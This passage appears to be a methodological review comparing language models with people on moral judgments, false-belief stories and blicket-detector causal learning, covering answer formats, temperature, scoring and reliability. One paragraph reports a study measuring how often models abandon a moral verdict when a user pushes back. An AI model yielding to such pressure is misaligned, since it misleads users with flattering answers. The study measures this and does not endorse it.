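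Wasson and colleagues found that averaging can hide how inconsistent a model's choices are. They gave five models pairs of one-sentence wrongs, such as a physical harm and a disloyalty, and asked which was worse. Each set of 21 pairs covered seven kinds of wrong, enough to check whether the model's choices fitted a single ranking. There were six sets per model, 30 in all, and the models saw each set in both orders. Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way in which the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 sets. Even GPT-5.2, the most consistent model, gave the same result in both orders for only three of its six sets. Yet when the researchers averaged over sets and orders, four of the five models produced a clear ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much as most people would rank them. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1, this averaged ranking matched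 none of the rankings from the model's individual sets.

The order of answer options can also affect single items even when it hardly changes the total. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated three answer options through every position in a test of social bias. Using one fixed order would have misstated the model's overall rate of declining to answer by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the items flipped between an answer and a refusal. In a study that compares models with people story by story, all of those flips would add noise.

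*GYROval* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether models favour an answer's position or its letter. To separate the two, a researcher needs four versions of each question, in which a given answer comes first or second and is labelled A or B. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) swapped the letters in this way and converted the results back before pooling them. *GYROval* also reports that telling the model the order is random does not remove the bias. If a provider returns only text, the researcher therefore has to run the different versions and average the results.

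### Free text and written reasoning

Free replies are closest to what users see, and any model can give them, but they are harder to score. Jones and colleagues asked people and GPT-3 why a character in a story had said something untrue, such as a white lie. Two research assistants scored all the answers in one batch with a published rubric, unaware that any came from a model, and a third settled disagreements. For questions about a Hemingway story, the researchers compared a new scorer's marks with earlier scorers' marks for the same human answers. The correlation was 0.98 for plain comprehension and 0.90 for direct questions about what characters felt or thought. It fell to 0.76 for the one question that tested whether readers mentioned mental states without being asked, which was the most open question and so the kind for which free replies are most useful.

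Large studies usually use software to score replies, and this can produce large errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) documents such errors in cybersecurity tests, but they can arise with any subject. One test cut off every reply at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts by writing out its reasoning, so the test recorded an empty answer, and letting the model finish raised its score by 85.9 points. Changing the rules for finding the answer in a reply typically moved scores by 1.3 points, but by 79.7 in the worst case. Researchers can easily catch errors of this size by reading a few dozen raw replies.

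A common compromise is a free reply that ends in a fixed line stating the verdict. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, used this format alongside yes/no questions and lettered options to rank ten recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by how often they drop a moral verdict when a user pushes back. The rankings from the different formats correlated at 0.78 to 0.93 when the user stated the opposite opinion, but at 0.30 to 0.63 when the user only disputed the answer. In the second case, which of two models seems more easily swayed depends heavily on the answer format.

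Letting a model reason before it answers measures what it can work out. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), adding "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to trick questions like the one about the coat raised a GPT-3 model's correct answers from 5% to 28%. The share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, while other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43%, so reasoning also changed the kind of mistake the model made. That model is obsolete, but researchers still have to choose whether to let a model reason first, because many current models can run with reasoning on or off.

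Reasoning also makes probabilities harder to use. The chance of an answer now depends on every line of reasoning the model might have written:

P(answer) = Σ over reasoning texts of P(answer | reasoning) × P(reasoning)

A single run shows only one term of this sum. After reasoning, the model may assign almost all its probability to one answer, then reach the opposite answer in the next run, so the researcher has to run it many times and count how often it gives each answer. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off to avoid these repeated runs, and they acknowledge that their models might choose more consistently with reasoning on.

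### Why a thousand runs are not a thousand people

Researchers who can't access a model's answer probabilities usually ask it the same question repeatedly instead. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* used 30 runs per item. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points with 30 runs and about 3 with 1,000. But more runs only give a more precise estimate of that one model's probability of giving an answer. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares this to repeatedly asking one participant the same question instead of asking different participants.

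People also differ in consistent ways. Someone who excuses Grace for putting the powder in the coffee may be lenient about other stories as well, and psychologists learn a lot from such patterns. Separate runs of a model can't show these patterns, because nothing links a run on one story to any particular run on the next. Asking several questions in one run does link the answers, but not necessarily in the way people's answers are linked. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, asked GPT-3.5 how satisfied it was with its relationship and with its life as a whole. The two answers are positively correlated in people, but they were negatively correlated across runs of the model.

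How much the runs vary depends partly on temperature, a setting that the researcher can often choose. If z is the raw score the model gives each token, and T is the temperature, then

P(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

If a model answers "permissible" 80% of the time and "forbidden" 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, the split is 94 to 6 at 0.5 and 67 to 33 at 2. Close to 0, the model answers "permissible" every time. The model itself is the same at each setting, so it makes little sense to choose a temperature because the spread of answers looks human. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction* kept the default temperatures of GPT-4 and GPT-4o to collect a "sample" of answers, and concedes that any resemblance to human variability is "highly contestable". Wasson and colleagues used 1 because that setting leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

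The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, can change a model's answers. In the conformity experiment, describing the model as warm and cooperative had this effect. Some researchers use the system prompt to assign personas, such as a retired teacher or a young conservative, hoping to get varied participants. Personas do add variety and can shift moral judgments, but they all run on the same model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The shift appeared both with personas in the prompt and with a version of the model trained to speak for particular groups, which suggests that it came from the underlying model.

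Models' answers also vary much less than people's. Park and colleagues ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. They could not analyze six of them as planned, including the trolley problem, because nearly every run gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on. In one study, GPT-3.5 described itself as maximally conservative in 1,026 of 1,030 runs. In another, it chose a kiss from a film star over $50 in all 1,040 runs.

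This uniformity distorts a common measure of effect size, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two conditions by the spread of the answers. In a study of how generous different gifts seem, d was 0.78 for people and 9.25 for GPT-3.5. A figure that large is hard to get unless the spread is tiny, so it doesn't show that the gifts affected the model's ratings twelve times as much as people's. Differences in raw percentages or scale points are safer for comparing models with people.

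Models newer than GPT-3.5 still give uniform answers. Huang and Zhang asked models for 21 verdicts on each of 240 moral stories. For the three models that a user's opinion swayed most, all 21 verdicts agreed on between 175 and 223 of the stories. Some agreement is expected because the stories come from a collection with consensus answers. Also, 21 matching verdicts can't rule out a minority answer that the model would give up to 13% of the time. Creativity tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a household object, provide a direct comparison with people. On these tasks, answers from a range of models resembled one another far more than people's answers did, according to Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*.

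### Scoring when people disagree

A story like Grace's has no answer key, but a model can be scored by comparing its probability for each answer with the share of people who gave that answer. Counting the majority's answer as correct is the simplest approach, but it ignores how divided people were. If 60% of people call an act permissible, a model that always answers "permissible" gets full marks, although it differs from people by 40 percentage points, while a model that gives that answer 45% of the time gets none, although it differs by only 15.

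The human shares are themselves estimates. With 20 participants per story and opinion evenly divided, the margin of error is about 22 points. Even a model that matched the whole population exactly would then miss the observed share by about 9 points on average. So the researcher needs to know how well people agree with one another before judging how well a model agrees with them. One way is to split the participants at random into two halves, average each half's answers to every story, and correlate the two sets of averages. Because each half is noisier than the full sample, a standard correction gives the reliability of the whole:

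reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at r = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75, and even a perfect predictor should correlate with people at only about 0.87, the square root of the reliability. A model that correlates with people at 0.65 therefore reaches three-quarters of that maximum. Trott and colleagues compared 41 models with people story by story, and the best accounted for 26% of the variation in human answers. The human figures are noisy, since only 613 people answered across 192 passages, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of 100%.

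Those 613 participants came from an original sample of 1,156. The analysis excluded 513 of the others because they could not say where the book started or ended up. This rule is sensible, but it means the human baseline reflects attentive readers. Including everyone would have made the models look better by comparison.

The last step is to allow for differences between stories. Sean's absence may matter a great deal in one story and hardly at all in another, so the analysis should have a term for each:

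log-odds of the answer = overall level + effect of the factor + this story's level + this story's departure from the average effect

The final two terms are random effects, which means the analysis treats the stories as a sample from all the stories the researcher might have written. Trott and colleagues let the effect of a character's knowledge vary across their 12 stories in this way.

### What to disclose

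Providers withdraw models and change what they return, so an exact repetition is often impossible within a year or two. To get as close as possible, another researcher needs to know:

- the exact version of each model, how the researcher accessed it, and the dates of the queries
- the full text of every prompt, including the system prompt, any persona and the answer instructions
- whether the answers are probabilities, letters or free text and, for probabilities, how much fell outside the listed answers
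- the temperature, the number of runs per item, whether reasoning was on, and any limit on the length of replies
- the orders and labels of the options, with results for each version as well as the average
- the rule or rubric for scoring replies, how well the scorers agreed, and what happened to unusable replies
- how many people answered each story, where they came from, who was excluded and why, and whether they saw the same wording as the models
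- the answers to each individual story, and the statistical model behind the main result

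## False-belief tests and what models do on them

Two kinds of story have dominated the debate over whether language models have a theory of mind. In an unexpected-transfer story, someone moves an object while its owner is away, as Anne does with Sally's marble. In an unexpected-contents story, a character finds a closed container with the wrong label, such as a bag that says "chocolate" but holds popcorn, and the respondent has to say what the character thinks is inside. Michal Kosinski wrote new stories of both kinds and gave them to 11 models. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone training for it, or the tests do not measure it.

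Jones and colleagues quote higher scores of 95% for GPT-4 and 90% for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, from Kosinski's 2023 preprint. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring. In the final version, published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it answered eight variants of a story correctly, including several in which the character's belief was true.

### Scoring both versions of a story

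True-belief variants matter because a respondent can pass a false-belief test while ignoring what the character saw, as with Mei and her oyster. The simplest way to do this is to always name the object's original location. The table compares this rule with two others on stories that each have a false-belief and a true-belief version.

| Rule | False-belief items | True-belief items | Balanced set | Both versions right |
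|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first location | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the current location | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The first rule would get a perfect score in a study with only false-belief items. It would score at chance on a balanced set of true- and false-belief items, and zero if the respondent had to answer both versions of a story correctly, which is how BigToM scored its false-belief items.

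Many papers report only the two separate accuracies, but these still limit what the matched score could be. If a respondent gets a share *a* of the false-belief versions right and a share *b* of the true-belief versions, then

a + b − 1 ≤ share of stories with both versions right ≤ the smaller of a and b

The left-hand side also measures how much the character's knowledge changes respondents' answers. When the character was away, the share of respondents naming the first location is *a*. When the character watched, only respondents who answer wrongly name it, so the share falls to 1 − *b*, a difference of *a* + *b* − 1.

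Some real models come uncomfortably close to the first rule. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reprint results that Kim and colleagues obtained in 2025 on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded collection of stories in the style of Sally and Anne. One of the models was OpenAI's o3-mini, an early reasoning model that can spend more or less effort on an answer:

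| o3-mini's reasoning effort | False-belief items | True-belief items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
| High | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |

Extra reasoning pushed the model's answers towards the first location, which raised its score on false-belief items but left its average across false-belief and true-belief items unchanged. If each story had come in both versions, the model at high effort would have got both right for 28% to 28.5% of them, barely above the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each answer. Not all reasoning models follow this pattern. OpenAI's o1 improved from 37% to 49% on true-belief items as its effort rose, and stayed above 95% on false-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, did better on true-belief items (80.5%) than on false-belief ones (38.5%).

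Scores fall further when a respondent must get more than two answers right. FANToM is a set of conversations in which some characters miss part of what the others say, and its hardest measure gives credit only if the model answers every question about a conversation correctly. In Kim and colleagues' results, o1-preview did this for 44.4% of conversations, GPT-4o for 11.1% and Llama 3.3 for none, although all three scored above 96% on a corrected version of BigToM. Part of that gap arises because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. A respondent who is right 90% of the time on each of eight independent questions gets all eight right only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Model scores on a strict measure should therefore be compared with human scores on the same measure, but these aren't always available. For example, each participant who responded to the 192 passages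 that Trott and colleagues wrote in 2022 saw only one passage, so the data can't show how often one person would get both versions of a story right.

### Altered stories

In 2023 Tomer Ullman made eight small changes to Kosinski's stories, four to the unexpected-contents story and four to the unexpected-transfer story. In one version of the contents story, the bag of popcorn is transparent, so the label no longer matters. In the others, the character cannot read, has heard from a trusted friend what is inside, or filled the container and wrote the label herself. The changes to the transfer story include putting the object on a container instead of in it, and asking about the person who moved it. Text-davinci-003 failed on the altered stories. Ullman concluded that "outlying failure cases should outweigh average success rates", but Jones and colleagues point out that he neither gave the stories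 to people nor tried the changes on a larger set.

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok 3 mini and an unspecified version of Claude, which they ran both with and without reasoning. A response got full credit if the answer and explanation were both right, and half credit if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. Seven of the altered stories had two scores each, for a maximum of 14. Claude scored 10 with reasoning and 7 without, while the other three models scored between 9 and 9.5.

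Most of the lost points came from two stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves the flower onto a suitcase and goes out too. The question is where Adu will look when he comes back and enters the room. The intended answer is the suitcase, because the flower is in plain view. Every model failed. In its reasoning, Claude labeled the story a "classic false belief task" and gave the classic answer, the chest. In the second story, the flower is moved from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit.

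De Haan and colleagues attribute the overall gain from reasoning to greater robustness. They argue that the underlying model could often reach the right answer already, and that training it to reason makes it do so more reliably. In an example that fits this account well, Jake packs toys into a shoe box, labels it himself, and then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Claude without reasoning said he would believe the box held shoes, then corrected itself as soon as it was asked why. De Haan and colleagues also draw on work by Yue and colleagues, who found that this kind of reasoning training makes models produce good solutions more often without adding solutions that the base model could never reach.

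The evidence for this is thin. The comparison rests on three points out of 14, and Claude with reasoning switched off is still a model that Anthropic trained to reason, so it cannot substitute for the base model. A direct test would give a base model each story many times and check whether it ever answers correctly. De Haan and colleagues suggest this test for models with a public base version, such as DeepSeek R1.

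Hu and colleagues' more basic objection to altered stories is that each twist adds something to work out, such as what one can see through a plastic bag, so the test becomes less about theory of mind and more about general reasoning. De Haan and colleagues similarly argue that the flower on the suitcase is trivial only for someone who can picture the room. Another problem is that the story ends by saying that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room", which invites the answer "chest". Without human answers, it is hard to say how many people would be misled.

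Ullman would reply that a respondent who understands how seeing leads to believing should answer correctly even when the bag is transparent. The ordinary Sally-Anne story also requires common sense, since the respondent has to realise that Sally cannot see through walls. A model that had memorised the usual answer would be expected to pass the familiar version, so failure on an unfamiliar version is more informative.

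Both sides have a point, and a control question can tell their explanations apart. The researcher asks whether Adu can see the flower when he comes in. If the model answers yes but still predicts that he will go to the chest, it has failed to infer what he believes from what he sees. If it answers no, it has misread the scene. The sentence Gandhi and colleagues added about the transparent container served the same purpose for GPT-4. Without such a control, a failure on an altered story shows that the model's success was narrower than it looked, but not which step went wrong.

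### Comparisons with adults and children

Kosinski took the children's scores from older studies. Other researchers soon gave models and people the same tests, and went beyond simple false beliefs. In 2023, Van Duijn and colleagues compared 11 models with children aged seven to ten on harder false-belief stories and tests of non-literal language. Most models did worse than the children, but some post-trained models did better. The researchers suggested that rewarding a model for helpful replies teaches it to take account of another person's perspective. In 2024, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did as well as or better than adults on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

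Street and colleagues tested whether models can follow chains of mental states, such as what Ann thinks Bob wants Carol to believe. A chain's order is the number of mental states in it. GPT-4 matched adults overall and did better than them at the sixth order, where people have trouble keeping track.

Jones and colleagues made the broadest comparison with people, using a set of six experiments called EPITOME. The main model they tested was text-davinci-002, a 2022 version of GPT-3. It scored 74% on the false-belief passages, and people scored 83%. When asked why a character had said something untrue, it did about as well as people, scoring 83% to their 86%.

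Jones and colleagues tested the model on stories with up to seven levels of mental states ("Anne knows that Bob believes that Charlie saw..."). The model fell to chance beyond the fifth level, while people stayed above chance at all seven. As a control, the same stories contained equally long chains with no mental states, such as who takes a class with whose sister. The model's accuracy did not drop on these, so the length of the chain can't explain its failure.

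The model did worst when it had to combine what a speaker knew with what the speaker said. "It's cold in here" may be a request to turn on the heater, but that is less likely if the speaker knows the heater is broken. The model took every such remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, and so scored 50%. People scored only about 62%. The difference was not statistically significant, but people's answers did shift with the speaker's knowledge.

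### What open models pick up from text

A single model is a poor basis for conclusions about language models in general. In 2026 Trott and colleagues gave their 192 passages to 41 models with public weights, released between 2023 and early 2025 and with up to 32 billion parameters. In 14 models (34%), the probabilities shifted reliably with whether the character had seen the object move. The best model's accuracy was 74.5% and the models' average was 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people.

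On a balanced set, the effect of the character's knowledge is twice the accuracy minus one, so it is about 65 percentage points for people, 49 for the best model and 13 for the average model. Twelve stories give little power to detect a weak effect, so the 34% shouldn't be taken as the share of models with some definite ability. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more points of accuracy. In a supplementary test, all seven larger models, most with about 70 billion parameters, were sensitive to what the character knew.

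Trott and colleagues wanted to know whether the statistics of language could account for what people do. They tried to predict each person's answer from the model's answer to the same passage and from the character's knowledge. Leaving out the control terms,

log-odds that a person names the first location = c₀ + c₁ × (model's log-odds) + c₂ × (whether the character saw the move)

If a model captured the full effect of the character's knowledge on people, c₂ would be close to zero. It was clearly different from zero for all 41 models. This is a demanding test, since a model that follows the same cues as people but less precisely will also produce a nonzero c₂. But the result agrees with the simpler finding that no model showed an effect as large as the human one, even though the models had seen far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime.

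Some of the passages end by saying that the character *thinks* the book is in the..., and the others by saying that she *goes to get* the book from the.... Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 open models and found that this small difference in wording changes the results a great deal. The table gives the accuracy of one family, OLMo 2, at the end of pretraining.

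| Parameters | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "goes to get" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 29% | 75% | 25% | 77% |
| 7 billion | 56% | 69% | 4% | 100% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 19% | 54% | 90% |
| 32 billion | 98% | 35% | 83% | 75% |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model is right on 94% of false-belief stories but does very badly on true-belief ones, because it names the first location most of the time in both. A test that used only false beliefs would miss this failure. The character's knowledge shifts the model's answers by only 13 percentage points with "thinks", compared with 44 with "goes to get", so the model is more sensitive to what the character saw when the passage doesn't mention thinking. If the two versions of each story are matched, the model gets both right at most 19% of the time with "thinks", which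 is below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The way people use "thinks" probably explains this. Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store will normally say that Alex *knows* it, so "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. A model trained on such sentences could learn that "thinks" often introduces a mistaken belief, and apply this even when the character saw everything that happened. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also shifted a model's internal activity along the difference between the two wordings, and in most conditions its accuracy changed as this explanation predicts.

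People show the same tendency. In Trott and colleagues' data, the word "thinks" multiplied the odds that a participant named the first location by about 2.8, in the middle of the models' range. Exposure to language could therefore fully explain this human error, though it doesn't fully explain people's sensitivity to what the character saw.

Across the 17 models, larger ones were more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones. Post-training as an assistant weakened the effect of "thinks", which gives some support to van Duijn and colleagues' idea about helpfulness. Training for reasoning strengthened the effect. But Kouwenhoven and colleagues measured the probabilities right after the story, without letting the reasoning models write anything first. Their result therefore shows how that training affects a model's answer before it reasons, and is weak evidence about the answers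 users get.

OLMo's training data are public, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched them for the 192 passages and found none. This rules out recall of these specific stories, which no study of a closed model can do, but the data still contain plenty of other text about Sally and Anne. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report a "strict" score, which requires a correct answer with both "thinks" and "goes to get". This pairing differs from the one that exposes the first-location rule, so anyone comparing strict scores between papers has to check which items each paper paired.

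### Models of late 2025

Newer models score close to the maximum on the standard stories. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 items in Chinese and English, covering 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, both about a year older than the strongest models of December 2026. These two scored above 80% overall, against 45% to 55% for the Llama 2 models of 2023. Most items from task types used in earlier benchmarks had average accuracies between 90% and 100%, which leaves little room for a new model to show improvement on them.

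Second-order false beliefs, about what one character thinks another believes, were still harder than first-order ones, by about 15% on average across the models. The models scored lowest by far on questions about what another person can see or otherwise perceive, with a median of about 20%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so the models may share a systematic mistake, or the answer key may contain errors. Either way, the result resembles the failures on the transparent bag and the flower on the suitcase, where models also had trouble working out what was visible.

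GPT-5.1 generated most of the items, and when its answer differed from the human annotators', an expert revised or discarded the item. This probably raised GPT-5.1's score, but Qwen3-235B did about as well without that advantage, so the effect may be small.

Researchers now test models with games as well as stories. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 play rock-paper-scissors against opponents that planned different numbers of steps ahead. GPT-5 adapted to these opponents better than people did.

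### Whether models make human mistakes

A model could match people's accuracy on false-belief tasks and still make different errors. Adults have a well-documented weakness on these tasks called the curse of knowledge, in which their own knowledge biases their predictions about someone who lacks it. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom measured this in 2007 with a story about a violin. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested OpenAI's models on a version of it in a paper published in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

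In one false-belief test, Alice puts her violin in the blue container, one of four, and goes outside. While she is away, her sister moves the violin and rearranges the containers. Respondents give the probability that Alice will look first in each container. Alice's belief is the same in every version, but respondents are told different things about where the violin is. One group learns only that it is now in "another container". A second group learns that it is in the red container, which now stands where the blue one used to be. A third learns that it is in the purple container, which stands somewhere else. Alice knows none of this, so it should not affect the answer.

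Knowing where the violin was raised the probability adults gave to Alice looking in that container by 11 percentage points, with a further 15-point effect when the container stood where the blue one had been, which made it a plausible place for her to look. Asking for percentages reveals this bias, because most people would still name the blue container if they could give only one answer.

GPT-5 assigned the blue container about 100% in all three conditions and at every level of reasoning effort, so it showed no curse of knowledge. Of the older models, GPT-4o-mini assigned the blue container only 12% to 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question were where the violin might be. GPT-4o did better when the prompt gave the violin's true location (about 77%) than when it didn't (43%), the reverse of the human bias. When it erred despite having that information, it often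 assigned 100% to whichever container now stood where the blue one had been.

Yongsatianchot ran 90 trials per condition for each model, but they all used the same story with different names, colours and objects. GPT-5 may also have known the literature. When Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer, it cited research findings in about half of its reasoning texts, typically that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those figures come from simpler experiments with two containers. GPT-5 accordingly predicted that people would give the blue container 80% to 85%, but they actually gave it between 59% and 71%. Only 15% to 21% of the texts mentioned that participants' own knowledge might affect their answers.

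Whether the missing bias is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Without it, an assistant can infer more accurately what a user knows. But researchers who use GPT-5 in place of human participants would get answers more accurate than people's, and a teaching assistant built on the model might underestimate how easily experts forget what beginners don't know.

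## Causal learning experiments from developmental psychology

In causal learning experiments, participants have to work out the facts from evidence, rather than being given them as in a false-belief story. Researchers can therefore compare how people and models search as well as what they conclude. *Detecting blickets* (Gopnik and Sobel, 2000) introduced the best-known device for this, the blicket detector, a machine that lights up and plays music when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. Children aged two to four watched some objects set off the machine and others fail to, and then said which ones were blickets.

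Working out which block starts a machine is a test of causal inference, not social reasoning. The learner doesn't need to understand anyone's beliefs or motives, and the task also differs from judging who caused a harm. A model's score is therefore no evidence about theory of mind. Researchers who study social reasoning can still learn from the method, because children, adults and models can all use the same machine, and every step of their search leaves a record.

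### Any blicket or all of them

Any one blicket turns the machine on under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires several together, just as a microwave oven needs both power and a press of the button.

*When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) compared how readily children and adults learn the two rules. In the conjunctive version of one experiment, participants first saw that objects A, B and C each failed to light the machine alone and that only A and C together lit it. They then saw a new object D fail alone three times, a new object E fail alone once, and D light the machine together with a third new object, F. If one blicket is enough to light the machine, F is a blicket and D is not, but if it takes two, both are. A participant's answer about D therefore shows which rule they carried over from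 the first set of objects.

Of the 25 children, most of them four or five years old, 92% called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the 28 adults. Only 32% of the children who had first seen a disjunctive machine called D a blicket, so the children were not just saying yes to everything. When asked to turn the machine on, 21 of the 25 children chose several objects, while 18 of the 28 adults chose one, so the adults were not just using the word more strictly.

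In *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017) tested the ages in between. They found that 56% of children aged six to seven called D a blicket, compared with 60% of those aged nine to eleven and 28% of those aged twelve to fourteen. The usual explanation is that everyone starts out expecting disjunctive rules, and adults need more evidence to give up that expectation because they have more experience behind it.

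Anyone adapting the task should check what "conjunctive" means in the original. In Lucas and colleagues' version, any two blickets were enough to light the machine, so E might still have been a blicket even though the machine lit without it. Most later versions for language models require every blicket to be on the machine, which would rule E out.

### What one test is worth

The participants in these experiments watched a demonstration that someone else had planned. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let adults and language models choose their own tests, and measured progress by counting the hypotheses that remained possible. Four objects give 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of blickets, including the empty set, and each set can go with either rule, so there are 32 hypotheses at the start. The gain from a test, in bits, is

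information gain = log₂(hypotheses before / hypotheses after)

A test that halves the number gains one bit, and getting from 32 to 1 takes five.

Suppose the learner puts object 1 on the machine alone. Under the disjunctive rule, the machine lights if object 1 is a blicket, true of 8 of the 16 sets. Under the conjunctive rule, it lights only if object 1 is the sole blicket, true of one set. (A machine with no blickets never lights.) If the machine lights, 9 hypotheses remain and the gain is log₂(32/9) = 1.83 bits. If it stays off, 23 remain and the gain is 0.48 bits. If all 32 hypotheses are equally likely, the average gain is 0.86 bits. Starting with two objects would be better, because the machine would light under 15 hypotheses and stay off under 17, for an average gain of about one bit.

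The best order of tests depends on the rule. The table shows how many hypotheses remain after each of four tests when objects 1 and 2 are the blickets.

| Tests, in order | Disjunctive rule | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each object alone | 9, 4, 2, 1 | 23, 18, 15, 13 |
| All the objects except one, leaving out each in turn | 21, 16, 13, 11 | 11, 6, 2, 1 |

Samiei and colleagues argue that a conjunctive rule takes more evidence to identify, which is true for someone who tests objects one at a time, but a learner who starts with nearly everything on the machine can identify it in four tests. On average, adults in their study started with single objects and moved gradually to pairs, running 9.6 tests under the conjunctive rule and 6.4 under the disjunctive one. Children may search differently. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*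 (2022), children exploring freely took about as many actions under one rule (12.45) as under the other (12.39).

The researchers used the count of 32 as their measure, but the learner may not have had it in mind. The human participants did not learn that there were two possible rules until they had finished testing.

### Adults and six models

Samiei and colleagues recruited 306 adults and renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that participants would be less likely to draw on the published research. One group of 102 adults chose their own tests, half of them with each rule. The other two groups of 102 relied on the results of those tests. Six language models also chose their own tests, in 24 trials per rule. A full solution had to identify exactly the right objects and the right rule.

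| | Conjunctive, solved | Disjunctive, solved | Average tests in solved conjunctive trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) | 10.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 8.0 |
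| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 12.0 |

Every model did worse on the conjunctive rule, as people did. DeepSeek-reasoner solved every disjunctive trial but only a third of the conjunctive ones, which shows most clearly why a study needs both rules. When models got the objects wrong, they usually misjudged just one, whereas 16% of the adults in the conjunctive condition got both the objects and the rule wrong.

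Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below "top human" performance on conjunctive rules. But they define top humans as participants who gave perfect answers, so this group scores 100% by construction. GPT-5 would also score 100% if only its successful trials were counted. Compared more fairly, with all the adults who chose their own tests, GPT-5 solved more conjunctive trials. Its successful searches were also about as short as those of successful adults. Gemini 2.5 Flash's were very inefficient, averaging nearly 14 tests when four objects allow only 15 different ones.

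GPT-5's lead is less certain than 24 trials would suggest. The trials used only six arrangements of blickets, each repeated four times at temperature 0, so the repeats probably added little information.

### Whether models share the adult bias

Early language models performed too poorly to address this question. *Comparing Machines and Children* reported in 2023 that LaMDA, a Google model, was largely unable to track the evidence in Lucas and colleagues' task. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned the detector into a text game. The model typed commands to put objects on the machine or take them off, then answered questions about the blickets and the rule. Models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 identified disjunctive rules reliably but struggled with conjunctive ones. This bias appeared across model families and sizes, and persisted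 when models were told to reason step by step. The models' inferences resembled those of adults more than those of children.

GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may have inherited the bias from their training data. This is plausible because adults wrote most of that data, but models don't resemble adults in all causal reasoning. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* gave more than 20 models problems in which two causes can produce the same effect. Most models did not make the typical human errors, such as lowering the probability of one cause too little after learning that the other was present.

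If a model starts out treating disjunctive rules as far more likely than conjunctive ones, it has little reason to test combinations of objects. To correct this, GX-Chen and colleagues had the model write down many hypotheses, discard duplicates and treat the rest as equally likely. The model was then told to choose tests that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible and to update the list after each result. With enough different hypotheses at the start, it did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones, even with eight objects, which allow 512 possible hypotheses.

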